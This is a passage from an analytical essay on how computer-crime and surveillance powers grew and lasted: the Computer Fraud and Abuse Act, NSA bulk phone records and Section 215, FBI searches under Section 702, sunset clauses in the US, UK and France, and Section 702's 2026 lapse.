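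Courts did most of the narrowing of this law. In 2012 the appeals court for the western states ruled that employees do not break it by misusing information they are allowed to see. The defendant, David Nosal, had allegedly persuaded former colleagues to take client information from their employer's database for his new business. Other appeals courts disagreed, and *Do Not Read This Article at Work* describes how some treated a breach of an employment contract or a website's terms as unauthorised access. Ohm points out in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* that the Supreme Court had declined to settle the disagreement before it finally took a case.

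That case was *Van Buren v. United States*, which the Court decided in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. He was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. By six votes to three, the justices held that people exceed their authorised access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, so a bad motive alone is not enough. The majority warned that the government's reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". It left open whether a written rule can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

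In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who test for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet. It also does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing, and an attorney general could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

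Companies also still use the Act. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under it over a browser whose AI agent could shop on Amazon's site for a customer. The customers had given permission but Amazon had not, so the case raises an old question under the 1986 Act, who can authorise access, in the new setting of AI agents.

### How well the ratchet thesis fits

No new surveillance power followed directly from the worm. The Defense Communications Agency probably took the most forceful emergency measure when it cut the links between the military and research networks at 11.30 on the Thursday morning. It restored them at 11 on the Friday. The worm had done no lasting damage and its author was an American student, so there was little pressure for anything stronger. A shock this mild can show that governments sometimes respond with restraint, but it is weak evidence of what they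 do after thousands of deaths.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act looks more like a ratchet. It expanded for more than twenty years, and the courts and the Justice Department then reversed only part of that expansion. *Van Buren* narrowed the conduct the law covers but left in place the definition that covers nearly every computer.

There is little evidence, however, that a crisis caused this growth, as the thesis requires. The worm probably contributed to the 1994 amendment, but the 1996 amendment, which did most to widen the law, followed no comparable shock. Even without that amendment, the spread of the internet would have brought most serious attacks under the 1986 definition, which already covered offences involving computers in different states. This fits Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule's view that technological change explains the growth of government powers better than emergencies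 do. The longer prison sentences introduced in 2001 and 2002 are better evidence for the ratchet, but they followed 9/11.

CERT fits Robert Higgs's point that institutions outlast the crisis that created them. But it has lasted because people still find flaws in software, and this permanent problem is a good reason to keep the office. Governments gave some national teams stronger powers decades later, and could have given the same powers to a police force or a telecoms regulator.

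## How surveillance powers widened in secret and found new uses

The surveillance that followed 9/11 grew mostly in secret, unlike the computer crime law, which Congress widened by public votes and defendants could challenge in open court. President Bush authorised the surveillance alone at first. A court that sits in secret later approved most of it, in one case under a law whose wording seemed to allow far less. Agencies also began to use the data and powers for purposes that had little to do with terrorism.

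### The programme Bush authorised in October 2001

On 4 October 2001, the day Senate leaders introduced their compromise version of the PATRIOT Act, Bush secretly ordered the NSA to start collecting communications without court approval. Officials did not know whether more attacks were coming, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The order covered the content of calls and emails between the United States and other countries when the NSA suspected a link to terrorism, as well as metadata collected in bulk (records of who contacted whom and when, but not what they said).

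Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, agents who wanted to listen to someone in the United States normally had to persuade a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first that the person was probably working for a foreign power. Administration lawyers argued that the president's wartime powers overrode this rule. Bush renewed his order about every 45 days, so the programme was always officially temporary.

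The first serious challenge came from inside the government. In March 2004 Justice Department lawyers refused to certify parts of the programme as lawful, above all the bulk collection of internet metadata. Bush renewed the programme without their certification, then backed down when senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk until July 2004, when the surveillance court approved the same collection under a different statute.

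The New York Times revealed the warrantless eavesdropping in December 2005. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general, one phone company then became uneasy about supplying call records on the president's authorization alone. The surveillance court issued an order for those records under Section 215 in May 2006. In January 2007 it also approved collecting the content of communications, but a second judge soon narrowed the terms. Congress replaced that arrangement with a six-month law in August 2007, then with Section 702 in 2008.

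Officials had drafts ready for the PATRIOT Act, but here they had a programme already running and needed a law to cover it. This probably led the lawyers to read Section 215 more broadly than they would have if collection had not yet begun.

### How every phone record became "relevant"

Section 215 let the FBI ask the surveillance court to make a company hand over "any tangible things", such as business records. In March 2006 Congress tightened the section by requiring the government to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. Two months later the court accepted that the call records of practically everyone in the country met this test. Its order gave no legal reasoning, and no judge of the court wrote an opinion explaining the interpretation until August 2013.

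The government began its argument with how courts use the word "relevant" in other settings. In lawsuits and grand jury investigations, a company may have to produce a large set of documents because a few of them matter. The government said that terrorists' unknown contacts were somewhere in the nation's call records, and that nobody could know in advance which records would reveal them. It argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts could find those contacts only by tracing links through a complete set of records covering several years.

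Government lawyers also pointed out that analysts could begin a search only from a number they reasonably suspected of a link to a terrorist group, and that the NSA had to delete records after five years. They argued that Congress had approved their interpretation when it renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, after the administration had offered members a classified account of the programme.

The argument has some basis, because tracing contacts works better with complete records. But it has no obvious limit, since records of bank transfers or hotel stays might also help a future search. Newspapers reported in 2013 that the CIA was already using Section 215 to collect records of international money transfers in bulk.

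The limit on starting numbers also protected fewer people than it might seem to. The NSA received new records every day, and analysts searched them outward from a "seed" number in steps called hops, according to Midpage's *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper* (2015). The first hop found everyone the seed had been in contact with, the second found those people's contacts, and until 2014 analysts could take a third. In a January 2014 report, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board illustrated the effect by assuming that each person has 75 contacts who have not yet appeared in the search.

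| Hops from the seed | New numbers | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 × 75 = 5,625 | 5,700 |
| 3 | 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 | 427,575 |

The true total could be much lower, since friends tend to share contacts. It could also be higher if the chain passed through a number that thousands of people call, such as a taxi firm's. The NSA used roughly 300 seeds in 2012. The board calculated that a year of searches at that rate could place the records of more than 120 million numbers in a separate store, which analysts could search without suspecting anyone in particular. President Obama cut the limit to two hops in January 2014, which in the board's example reduces one search from 427,575 numbers to 5,700.

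### Exposure and the appeal ruling

The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the Guardian published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. The order, according to the law firm ZwillGen, directed the phone company Verizon to hand over records "every day, on all telephone calls". Three months earlier, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clapper and other officials within days of the leak.

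A majority of the oversight board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not permit the collection, as EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014) reports. The vote was three to two, with Jim Dempsey, the early critic of the secret-search provision, in the majority. The board also rejected the claim that Congress had approved the interpretation by renewing the law, objecting that accepting it would "undermine the public's ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt, 2014).

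The Second Circuit, the appeals court that had upheld Robert Morris's conviction, reached a similar conclusion on 7 May 2015 in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The statute required the records to be relevant to an authorised investigation, but the government was treating all its counterterrorism work as a single, endless investigation. It conceded that most of the records were not directly relevant. In a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe, the judges wrote that the government still counted them as relevant because they might help the NSA "at some unknown time in the future".

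The judges did not think the comparison with grand juries helped the government. A grand jury's demand for documents may be very large, but the facts under investigation limit it to particular people and a particular period. The collection of call records had no such limits. Section 215 also could not be used for a "threat assessment", a preliminary inquiry that comes before an investigation. The judges thought it unlikely that Congress would forbid the FBI to collect records for a preliminary inquiry but let it collect everyone's records without any specific inquiry.

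The Second Circuit also agreed with the board that renewing the law did not amount to approving its secret interpretation, because few members of Congress had known the details and the public had known nothing. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and they left the lower court to reconsider whether to halt it, according to Justia's *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015).

More than a dozen judges of the surveillance court had approved the collection by then. Their agreement deserves less weight than the number suggests, because only government lawyers had appeared before them. The Second Circuit was one of the first courts to consider the question with an opponent in the room. (The trial judge in the same case, who had also heard both sides, had ruled for the government.)

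Less than a month after the ruling, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection of business records and left call records with the phone companies. According to PCLOB, the government could still obtain records within two hops of a specific term, such as a phone number. The NSA had to meet the same standard of suspicion as before. The surveillance court let the old programme restart for a 180-day transition, despite the ACLU's objections, and the programme ended in November 2015. The Second Circuit declined to stop it sooner. In a later opinion quoted by the blog emptywheel (2015), its judges wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding of the key term 'relevance'".

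Even with collection limited to two hops, the NSA received about 534 million call records, including duplicates, under 40 court orders in 2017.

Posner and Vermeule expect voters who see emergency powers persist to demand stricter terms. Voters could not do that here for seven years, because they did not know how officials were using the law. Congress ended the bulk programme within two years of the public finding out, which fits this prediction quite well. But the public found out only because a contractor broke the law. No ordinary check on the government had revealed the programme.

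### How Section 702 works

Section 702 grew out of the part of Bush's programme that collected content. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send certifications to the surveillance court. These set out the kinds of foreign intelligence they want and come with rules for choosing targets and for keeping, sharing and searching what agencies collect. A judge decides whether the certifications and rules meet the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, but does not approve individual targets.

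Analysts choose the targets. A target must be a foreigner whom the analyst reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to have, receive or communicate the kind of intelligence a certification covers. The analyst selects an email address or phone number the target uses, and the government orders an American provider to supply the messages. The NSA and the FBI collect them, and the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center can also search parts of the results.

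The number of targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 291,824 in 2024 and 349,823 in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). The FBI receives messages only from targets relevant to its full national security investigations. These targets made up about 3 percent of the total in 2025, or roughly 10,600.

Americans' messages enter the database through the people they write to. If an engineer in Ohio emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target, the NSA obtains the email and the reply. Neither person needs to have done anything wrong, since the supplier may be a target only for knowing something about a foreign government. Agencies are not allowed to target the engineer, or to target the supplier as a pretext for reading the engineer's mail. But they can keep these messages, within limits, and search them later. The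 government has never published an estimate of how many Americans' messages it holds.

ODNI says Section 702 does not permit bulk collection, because analysts must decide separately on each address or number. That does distinguish it from the phone records programme, which took everyone's records and looked for suspects afterwards. But a programme with 350,000 targets, many of them suspected of no wrongdoing, still collects the messages of a very large number of people who are of no intelligence interest.

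### From terrorism to other purposes

An FBI employee can search the database for an American's name, phone number or email address and read any matching messages collected from the targets' accounts. The FBI did not publish a count of these searches until 2022.

| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans | What the figure counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | Up to 3.4 million | Searches, including repeats |
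| 2022 | 119,383 | Different search terms |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Different search terms |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Different search terms |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Different search terms |

The change in counting makes the first fall look steeper than it was. The old method gives a figure of about 200,000 for 2022, according to *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*, a Just Security article by critics of the searches. The 2021 total is also less alarming than it looks, because PCLOB's staff attribute nearly all the searches in the first half of that year to one FBI employee, who was looking for possible American victims of Russian attempts to hack critical infrastructure. These figures count permanent residents and companies as Americans.

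Other searches were much harder to defend. FBI staff looked for the communications of protesters, journalists and members of Congress, and one search covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Until 2024 the FBI could search the data purely for evidence of an ordinary crime. In 2018 Congress began requiring a court order before agents could read the results of some of these searches. As of September 2023 the FBI had never applied for one, although PCLOB notes a handful of cases in which the law required one.

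The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 in 2024, banned most crime-only searches. Their number still rose from 113 in 2024 to 1,081 in 2025, because the law allows searches for material that the government must preserve or disclose in court cases. Such searches can help defendants, since prosecutors have to hand over evidence in their favour. ODNI also reports that between 2023 and 2025 the FBI opened no ordinary criminal investigation of an American on the basis of Section 702 data. If that is right, the most feared form of reuse, using foreign intelligence to start routine prosecutions, has recently been rare or absent.

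The official purposes of Section 702 have widened. In 2023 the surveillance court let the NSA search the data for links between terrorism and foreigners applying to travel to the United States. A year later it let the NSA search for their links to drug trafficking as well. The NSA told PCLOB that the change helped it find connections to "a myriad of transnational criminal activity", a broader category than drug trafficking. In April 2025 the court approved a new certification for collecting intelligence on the international drug trade. The court had rejected the first version in February because the rules did not state clearly enough when agencies could use information about Americans.

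Using the programme against drugs is easier to defend than the secret reading of Section 215, because Congress voted openly for the drug certification in 2024 and synthetic opioids kill far more Americans than terrorists do. But legislators only had to add a category to an existing programme, so they did not have to decide whether they would have created a warrantless programme to fight drugs.

Secret searches under Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act changed purpose faster, or perhaps never changed. The Administrative Office of the US Courts counts requests for these searches, including requests to extend the delay before police tell the occupant.

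| Year to the end of September | Requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

Police broke no rule by using the power this way, and its supporters had wanted it for drug investigators before the attacks. The figures count as evidence of reuse only if one accepts the government's stated purpose for the PATRIOT Act, which was fighting terrorism.

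British newspapers told a similar story about local councils' use of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, which they often wrongly called an anti-terror law. Parliament passed the Act more than a year before 9/11, partly to give existing covert methods a legal basis, and its purposes always included preventing ordinary crime. In 2002 ministers proposed letting councils and many other public bodies obtain phone and internet records. They withdrew the plan after a public outcry, but Parliament approved a narrower version at the end of 2003.

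Councils' requests for such records rose each year, from 1,553 in 2008 to 2,130 in 2011, according to the commissioner who oversaw the system. They made up less than half a percent of all requests each year, and councils could not obtain the most revealing data, such as a phone's location. The Act also covered following people in secret. In 2008 Poole council watched a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. The family did live there, and a tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance had been unlawful. Since November 2012 councils have needed a magistrate's approval, and they can generally follow people in secret only when investigating offences that carry at least six months in prison.

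### Why reuse is cheap

Most of the effort and expense of surveillance comes at the start, when an agency has to obtain legal authority, compel companies to cooperate, build the storage and train staff. After that, another search takes a few seconds, and a new purpose may need only a revised procedure. People whose messages appear in a search almost never find out, so few can complain or sue. Each new group of users, such as drug investigators or visa officers, also has a reason to defend the programme at the next renewal, much as Higgs expected of people who build careers inside a wartime system.

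Software can make surveillance data even easier to search. FBI employees often search several databases at once, and for years the system included Section 702 data unless they chose to leave it out. In summer 2021 the FBI reversed the setting, so employees had to choose to include it. Searches for Americans fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second, a drop of 93 percent. The new setting doesn't explain the whole drop, because the huge searches for Russia's victims took place in the first half, and in June the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more search terms.

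Making searches harder also deters useful ones. Employees now have to write a justification, fill in a long form and get approval, and a mistake can lead to discipline. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that some employees may be avoiding justified searches for these reasons. There are anecdotal reports of staff reading through the data by hand instead, which is slower and may expose more people's messages.

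It takes an agency little effort to run a search that warns a hospital about hackers or one that finds a politician's donors. That ease explains why agencies will try both, but it doesn't help decide which to allow. This seems the strongest argument for treating reuse as a separate decision.

### Whether the reforms worked

The government tells its critics that the abuses are largely over. Between 2021 and 2023 the FBI changed the default setting, required approval for sensitive searches and set escalating penalties for negligence. The 2024 law made most of these changes binding. It also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve almost every search for an American beforehand and the Justice Department to audit it afterwards.

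Official figures show high compliance. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports a rate of 98.9 percent, and PCLOB reports 98.66 percent for the first year after the 2024 law. At that rate, the current number of searches would include roughly 100 faulty ones a year.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG), also found a real improvement. The FBI no longer seemed to be carrying out the "widespread noncompliant querying" of a few years before, the office concluded, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). But the review covered only one year, and the office would not say that the problems were "entirely in the past" (CQ-Roll Call, 2025). The FBI had meanwhile considered letting supervisors who are not lawyers approve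 some searches. It set the idea aside but kept the option open, DOJ OIG notes.

PCLOB's favourable assessment also has less institutional backing than the board's earlier reports, because the staff published it when the board had only one member, too few to vote on its conclusions.

Auditors can check only the searches that the system records. In August 2024 Justice Department reviewers noticed a tool in one of the FBI's main databases. After retrieving a foreign target's messages, an employee could open a list of everyone who had been in contact with the target, pick a name and see only that person's messages. If the person was American, this was legally a search for an American's communications. The FBI had not treated it as one, so it required no approval or justification and did not count these searches. The tool had been in use since 2014. The FBI switched it off in February 2025 and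 later brought it back with the required checks.

PCLOB's staff think the risk to privacy was probably minimal, because the filter nearly always showed messages the employee had already retrieved. Critics in Just Security reply that nobody knows how many searches took place or whether they were justified. Both points seem right. The tool gave employees little new access, but the rules on approval and justification cover singling out one American's messages.

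A secret ruling from March 2026 suggests that the problem extended beyond one tool. The surveillance court approved another year of collection but objected to filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals or records, according to VPNLab (2026), citing WIRED. Agencies must "re-engineer the filter tools", according to government talking points obtained by the New York Times and quoted in The American Prospect (2026). The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, says the filters reportedly include a second one at the FBI and similar tools at the NSA and CIA. If so, the 2025 figures for all three agencies are incomplete. The Justice Department is appealing, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported, citing the Times.

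The public can't check these accounts because the government has not released the ruling. The legal deadline for declassifying it passed in mid-September (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). The ruling was still secret at the end of October, and Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff had demanded an explanation by 6 November.

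The fall in ordinary FBI searches is probably real, because it is very large and a filter that works only on messages already retrieved could not have replaced most of the missing searches. The compliance rate is less convincing, because it covers only the searches that the FBI recognised as searches.

The lower numbers also weaken an old argument against requiring warrants. When the FBI was making 200,000 searches a year, the government said that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would require a warrant only when a search finds something, so between 62 and 98 percent of searches would not need one, according to the estimate in Just Security. At the 2025 level, that leaves between 150 and 2,800 applications a year. The surveillance court issued fewer than 300 individual orders in 2025, so the upper figure would still be a heavy load, but Congress could plausibly provide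 enough judges.

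## Why expiry dates rarely end emergency powers

Congress took up FBI searches in 2018 and 2024 mainly because Section 702 was about to expire, and the bills that limited those searches also renewed the power. A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators often add one to an emergency law so that they can reconsider it once people are less frightened. American, British and French legislators have all done this with counterterrorism powers, and most of those powers lasted well beyond their first expiry date.

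### What a sunset clause changes

A law with a sunset clause ends unless legislators renew it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that this matters most for powers a president wants to keep. Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to repeal a permanent power over a president's veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Opponents can end a temporary power by blocking its renewal in one chamber. In the Senate, 41 members can usually do that by refusing to end the debate. The president therefore has to make a case for keeping the power, and legislators have to address the subject even if they would rather avoid it.

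Lauenroth compares Section 702 with the 2001 law that authorised military force against those responsible for 9/11. The 2001 law has no end date, and President Obama later relied on it to fight Islamic State. Congress repeatedly failed to revise that law but has debated and amended Section 702 several times. Section 702's sunset clause probably explains some of the difference, though legislators may also find it easier to argue about search rules than about a war that troops are already fighting.

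### The PATRIOT Act's temporary provisions

Congress gave sixteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act an expiry date. In 2004 it added a "lone wolf" power with the same date. This power let investigators ask a court to approve surveillance of a foreigner suspected of terrorism without showing a link to any foreign group.

| Date | What happened | New expiry date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October 2001 | Sixteen provisions became law with an end date | 31 December 2005 |
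| 17 December 2004 | Congress added the lone wolf power | 31 December 2005 |
| 30 December 2005 | Short extension | 3 February 2006 |
| 3 February 2006 | Short extension | 10 March 2006 |
| 9 March 2006 | Fourteen of the sixteen became permanent; roving wiretaps, Section 215 and the lone wolf power stayed temporary | 31 December 2009 |
| 19 December 2009 | Extension inside a military spending bill | 28 February 2010 |
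| 27 February 2010 | One-year extension | 28 February 2011 |
| 25 February 2011 | Three-month extension | 27 May 2011 |
| 26 May 2011 | Four-year extension | 1 June 2015 |
| 2 June 2015 | The USA FREEDOM Act revived the three powers a day after they lapsed, and banned bulk collection | 15 December 2019 |
| 21 November 2019 | Extension inside a stopgap spending bill | 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | All three lapsed | None |

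The Patriot Act's first renewal met serious opposition. On 16 December 2005, the day the New York Times printed its story on Bush's warrantless eavesdropping, the bill's supporters in the Senate failed to get the 60 votes they needed to end debate. The law that passed the following March let companies challenge Section 215 orders in court and required the Justice Department's inspector general to audit their use. But it also removed the expiry date from most of the provisions.

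In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the law professor David Cole (2005) urged Congress to review not only the sixteen expiring provisions of the Patriot Act but also the rest of the Act and what the executive was doing outside it. An expiry date can draw attention away from powers that lack one, such as the secret searches allowed by Section 213.

Daniel Lungren, a Republican congressman, considered the three remaining temporary powers critical (Lungren, in *A Congressional Perspective on the PATRIOT Act Extenders*), and Congress kept extending them. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* counts seven renewals of Section 215 before the reform of 2015, and argues that the reform needed both the deadline and Edward Snowden's leak. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* adds that without a deadline the argument over phone records might have dragged on and left the programme intact.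 The timing supports both claims, since Congress passed no reform for nearly two years after the leak, then acted within a day or so of the deadline. But the Second Circuit had ruled against the programme less than four weeks earlier, so the deadline doesn't fully explain the reform.

The final lapse was close to an accident. The House passed a renewal in March 2020 by 278 to 136, and the Senate passed its own version in May by 80 to 16. President Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former adviser to his campaign, then threatened a veto. House leaders cancelled their vote, and the chambers never agreed on a text.

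Little changed immediately when Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The FBI could still use it in investigations that had begun before that date, or for offences committed before then. For newer cases, it went back to a narrower pre-9/11 power that covered records from a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms. The NSA had already shut down what remained of its phone records programme in 2019.

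### Berman's argument that sunset clauses backfire

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that sunset clauses help to entrench the laws they are supposed to correct. Her argument has three premises:

1. Legislators with doubts about an emergency law are more willing to vote for it if it will expire, so sunset clauses help such laws to pass.
2. Supporters of sunset clauses make inaccurate assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date, above all that the crisis atmosphere will have passed.
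3. Supporters also overlook how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy.

If all three are right, harsh laws pass more easily and nobody corrects them later. Berman concludes that people who worry about civil liberties should stop treating sunset clauses as a safeguard.

The PATRIOT Act is poor evidence that sunset clauses help laws to pass. The bill the Senate approved on 11 October 2001 had no sunset clauses. They mattered more in the House, but the Act would very likely have passed without them six weeks after the attacks. Lauenroth similarly objects that Berman's side mistakes a correlation for a cause.

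Better evidence for Berman's argument came in 2024, eleven years after she wrote. In April of that year, House Republicans blocked a bill to renew Section 702 for five years. Their leaders cut the term to two years to win some of them over, and the House then passed the bill by 273 votes to 147. The early expiry date clearly gained votes for the renewal. It also created the deadline that Congress missed in 2026, and so later helped to end the power.

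She is largely right that expiry dates don't reliably arrive in calmer times. The House voted to renew the PATRIOT Act powers on 21 July 2005, two weeks after suicide bombers killed 52 people in London and on the same day a second group's attack there failed. Legislators also didn't always have better information by then. Senator Jon Kyl's office complained that the Justice Department had not supplied a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions, according to FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act*. Still, the government's difficulties in December 2005 and after June 2013 suggest that Congress reviews these powers more critically when newspapers reveal how agencies use them.

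Presidents seem to have an outsized influence on what happens at the deadline, but they don't always use it to keep the power. Bush pressed for permanent powers and got most of them. But Obama supported ending bulk collection in 2015, and Trump did more than anyone to stop the renewal in 2020.

Even if Berman were right about all of this, sunset clauses would be worse than no sunset clauses only if Congress would otherwise have passed weaker laws or later repealed them. The PATRIOT Act allows a rough comparison. Of the seventeen powers that had expiry dates by the end of 2004, three have ended, while the permanent powers over secret searches and national security letters are still law. Congress presumably put dates on the provisions it trusted least, so the two groups are not fully comparable. But majorities in both chambers voted to renew the three powers in 2020, so those powers would surely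 still exist if ending them had required a repeal. Berman makes a good case that sunset clauses are weak, but a much less convincing one that they are harmful.

### How Britain and France made temporary powers permanent

Parliament had to renew Britain's 1974 Act against the IRA every six months, and from 1976 once a year. The vote soon became routine, as the yearly renewal of US pipeline directives later did. Members of Parliament could accept or reject the renewal order but could not amend it. The Labour Party, whose own Home Secretary, Roy Jenkins, had introduced the law, voted against renewal for years while in opposition and lost every time. Jenkins wrote in his 1991 memoir that he did not regret the Act but would have been horrified in 1974 to learn that it would last nearly two decades.

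The Terrorism Act 2000 replaced the temporary powers and has no expiry date. Britain made its powers permanent two years after the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland that had prompted them, which is good evidence for the ratchet thesis. But ministers had let the power to exclude people from Great Britain lapse in 1998, and the new Act required a judge, rather than a minister, to approve longer detention without charge. At the same time, the Act widened the definition of terrorism to cover violence for religious and ideological causes anywhere in the world.

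France reached the same point in less than two years. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, as gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. Under a 1955 law from the Algerian War, the emergency could last only twelve days without a parliamentary vote. The National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament extended the emergency five more times.

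On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week, Parliament extended the emergency by six months. The emergency powers probably could not have stopped the driver, since they were already in force when he attacked, but ending them had become politically impossible.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed weaker versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials can still search homes, but a judge has to approve the search first. They can no longer confine a suspect to one address for much of the day, though they can forbid someone to leave their town. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them once and then made them permanent in July 2021.

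In both countries, legislators let the temporary law end because a permanent one already covered most of what it did. Someone who checked only whether the temporary law had ended would count both as successes for sunset clauses. The permanent laws were milder in some respects, so the expiry dates may have led to better laws even though they did not end the powers.

### How Section 702 came to lapse

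Section 702 first came up for renewal at the end of 2012, and the Senate debated it with four days left. Senator Ron Wyden proposed an amendment requiring the government to say whether it could estimate how many Americans' messages it had collected. Supporters of the bill answered that any change would send it back to the House too late, using a deadline meant to force a review as an argument against one. Senators rejected the amendment by 52 votes to 43, and Obama signed a five-year renewal on 30 December.

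The next renewal, in January 2018, extended Section 702 to the end of 2023. Congress then extended it to 19 April 2024. In the debate before that deadline, a House amendment requiring a warrant for searches about Americans failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Lauenroth notes that the Senate approved the renewal in the early hours after the deadline. Section 702 had therefore technically lapsed once, for a few minutes or hours, before what DiMolfetta (2026), in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*, described as its first expiry.

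In April 2026, between the short extensions, the House passed a three-year renewal, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats said he was unfit to oversee sensitive programmes. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against moving ahead with an extension. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that seven Republicans joined the Democrats and that a key objection was the lack of a warrant requirement.

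The House voted on 11 June under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (2026) reports that the extension failed by 198 votes to 218. It would also have failed under the normal rules, which require a simple majority. Only seven Democrats supported it, compared with 147 for the 2024 renewal (House Intelligence Committee Democrats, 2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat and one of the programme's main defenders, compared giving it to Pulte to putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". Nineteen Republicans also voted no, some of them because the bill had no warrant rule. If Democrats had voted as they did in 2024, the extension would have passed easily.

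### Why collection may continue until March 2027

Under the 2008 law that created Section 702, any "order, authorization, or directive" in effect when the section expires stays valid until its own end date, as Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains. The companies' protection from lawsuits also continues. Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026) reports that the surveillance court last gave its approval on 17 March 2026, which allows the government to continue until 17 March 2027. A company that refused to comply would risk fines of at least $250,000 a day.

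Himes objected before the vote that nobody had tested this theory in court. No court has tested the current clause, but the surveillance court has ruled on a very similar one. When the temporary law before Section 702 expired in 2008, Yahoo refused to obey an order issued under it. The surveillance court held that the order was still valid and that the court could still enforce it. The appeals court upheld the decision, although the Congressional Research Service notes that it did not discuss whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. Congress has since made the clause clearer, so a challenge would probably fail.

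Once the certification expires, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Many of the roughly 350,000 targets would not meet that standard. On 6 June, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the same information. If necessary, the agencies were to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order could avoid the expiry date entirely because, like Bush's secret programme of 2001, it would rely on presidential authority alone.

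### The attempt to restore it, and the dispute over warrants

Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported in July that neither chamber was in a hurry any longer, partly because collection was continuing. Trump had also made a deal harder by announcing, two days after the lapse, that he opposed a renewal unless Congress attached his voter identification bill, which lacked the votes to pass the Senate (Roll Call's *Fight night* (2026)).

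Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which gave supporters of the renewal a reason to pass it in the several weeks the old Congress had left. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill. Himes, who expected to lead the House Intelligence Committee in the new Congress, also wanted to finish before that Congress met. Otherwise, he said, Congress would pass "a very different 702" early in 2027. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, took this as an admission that a renewal without changes would probably fail.

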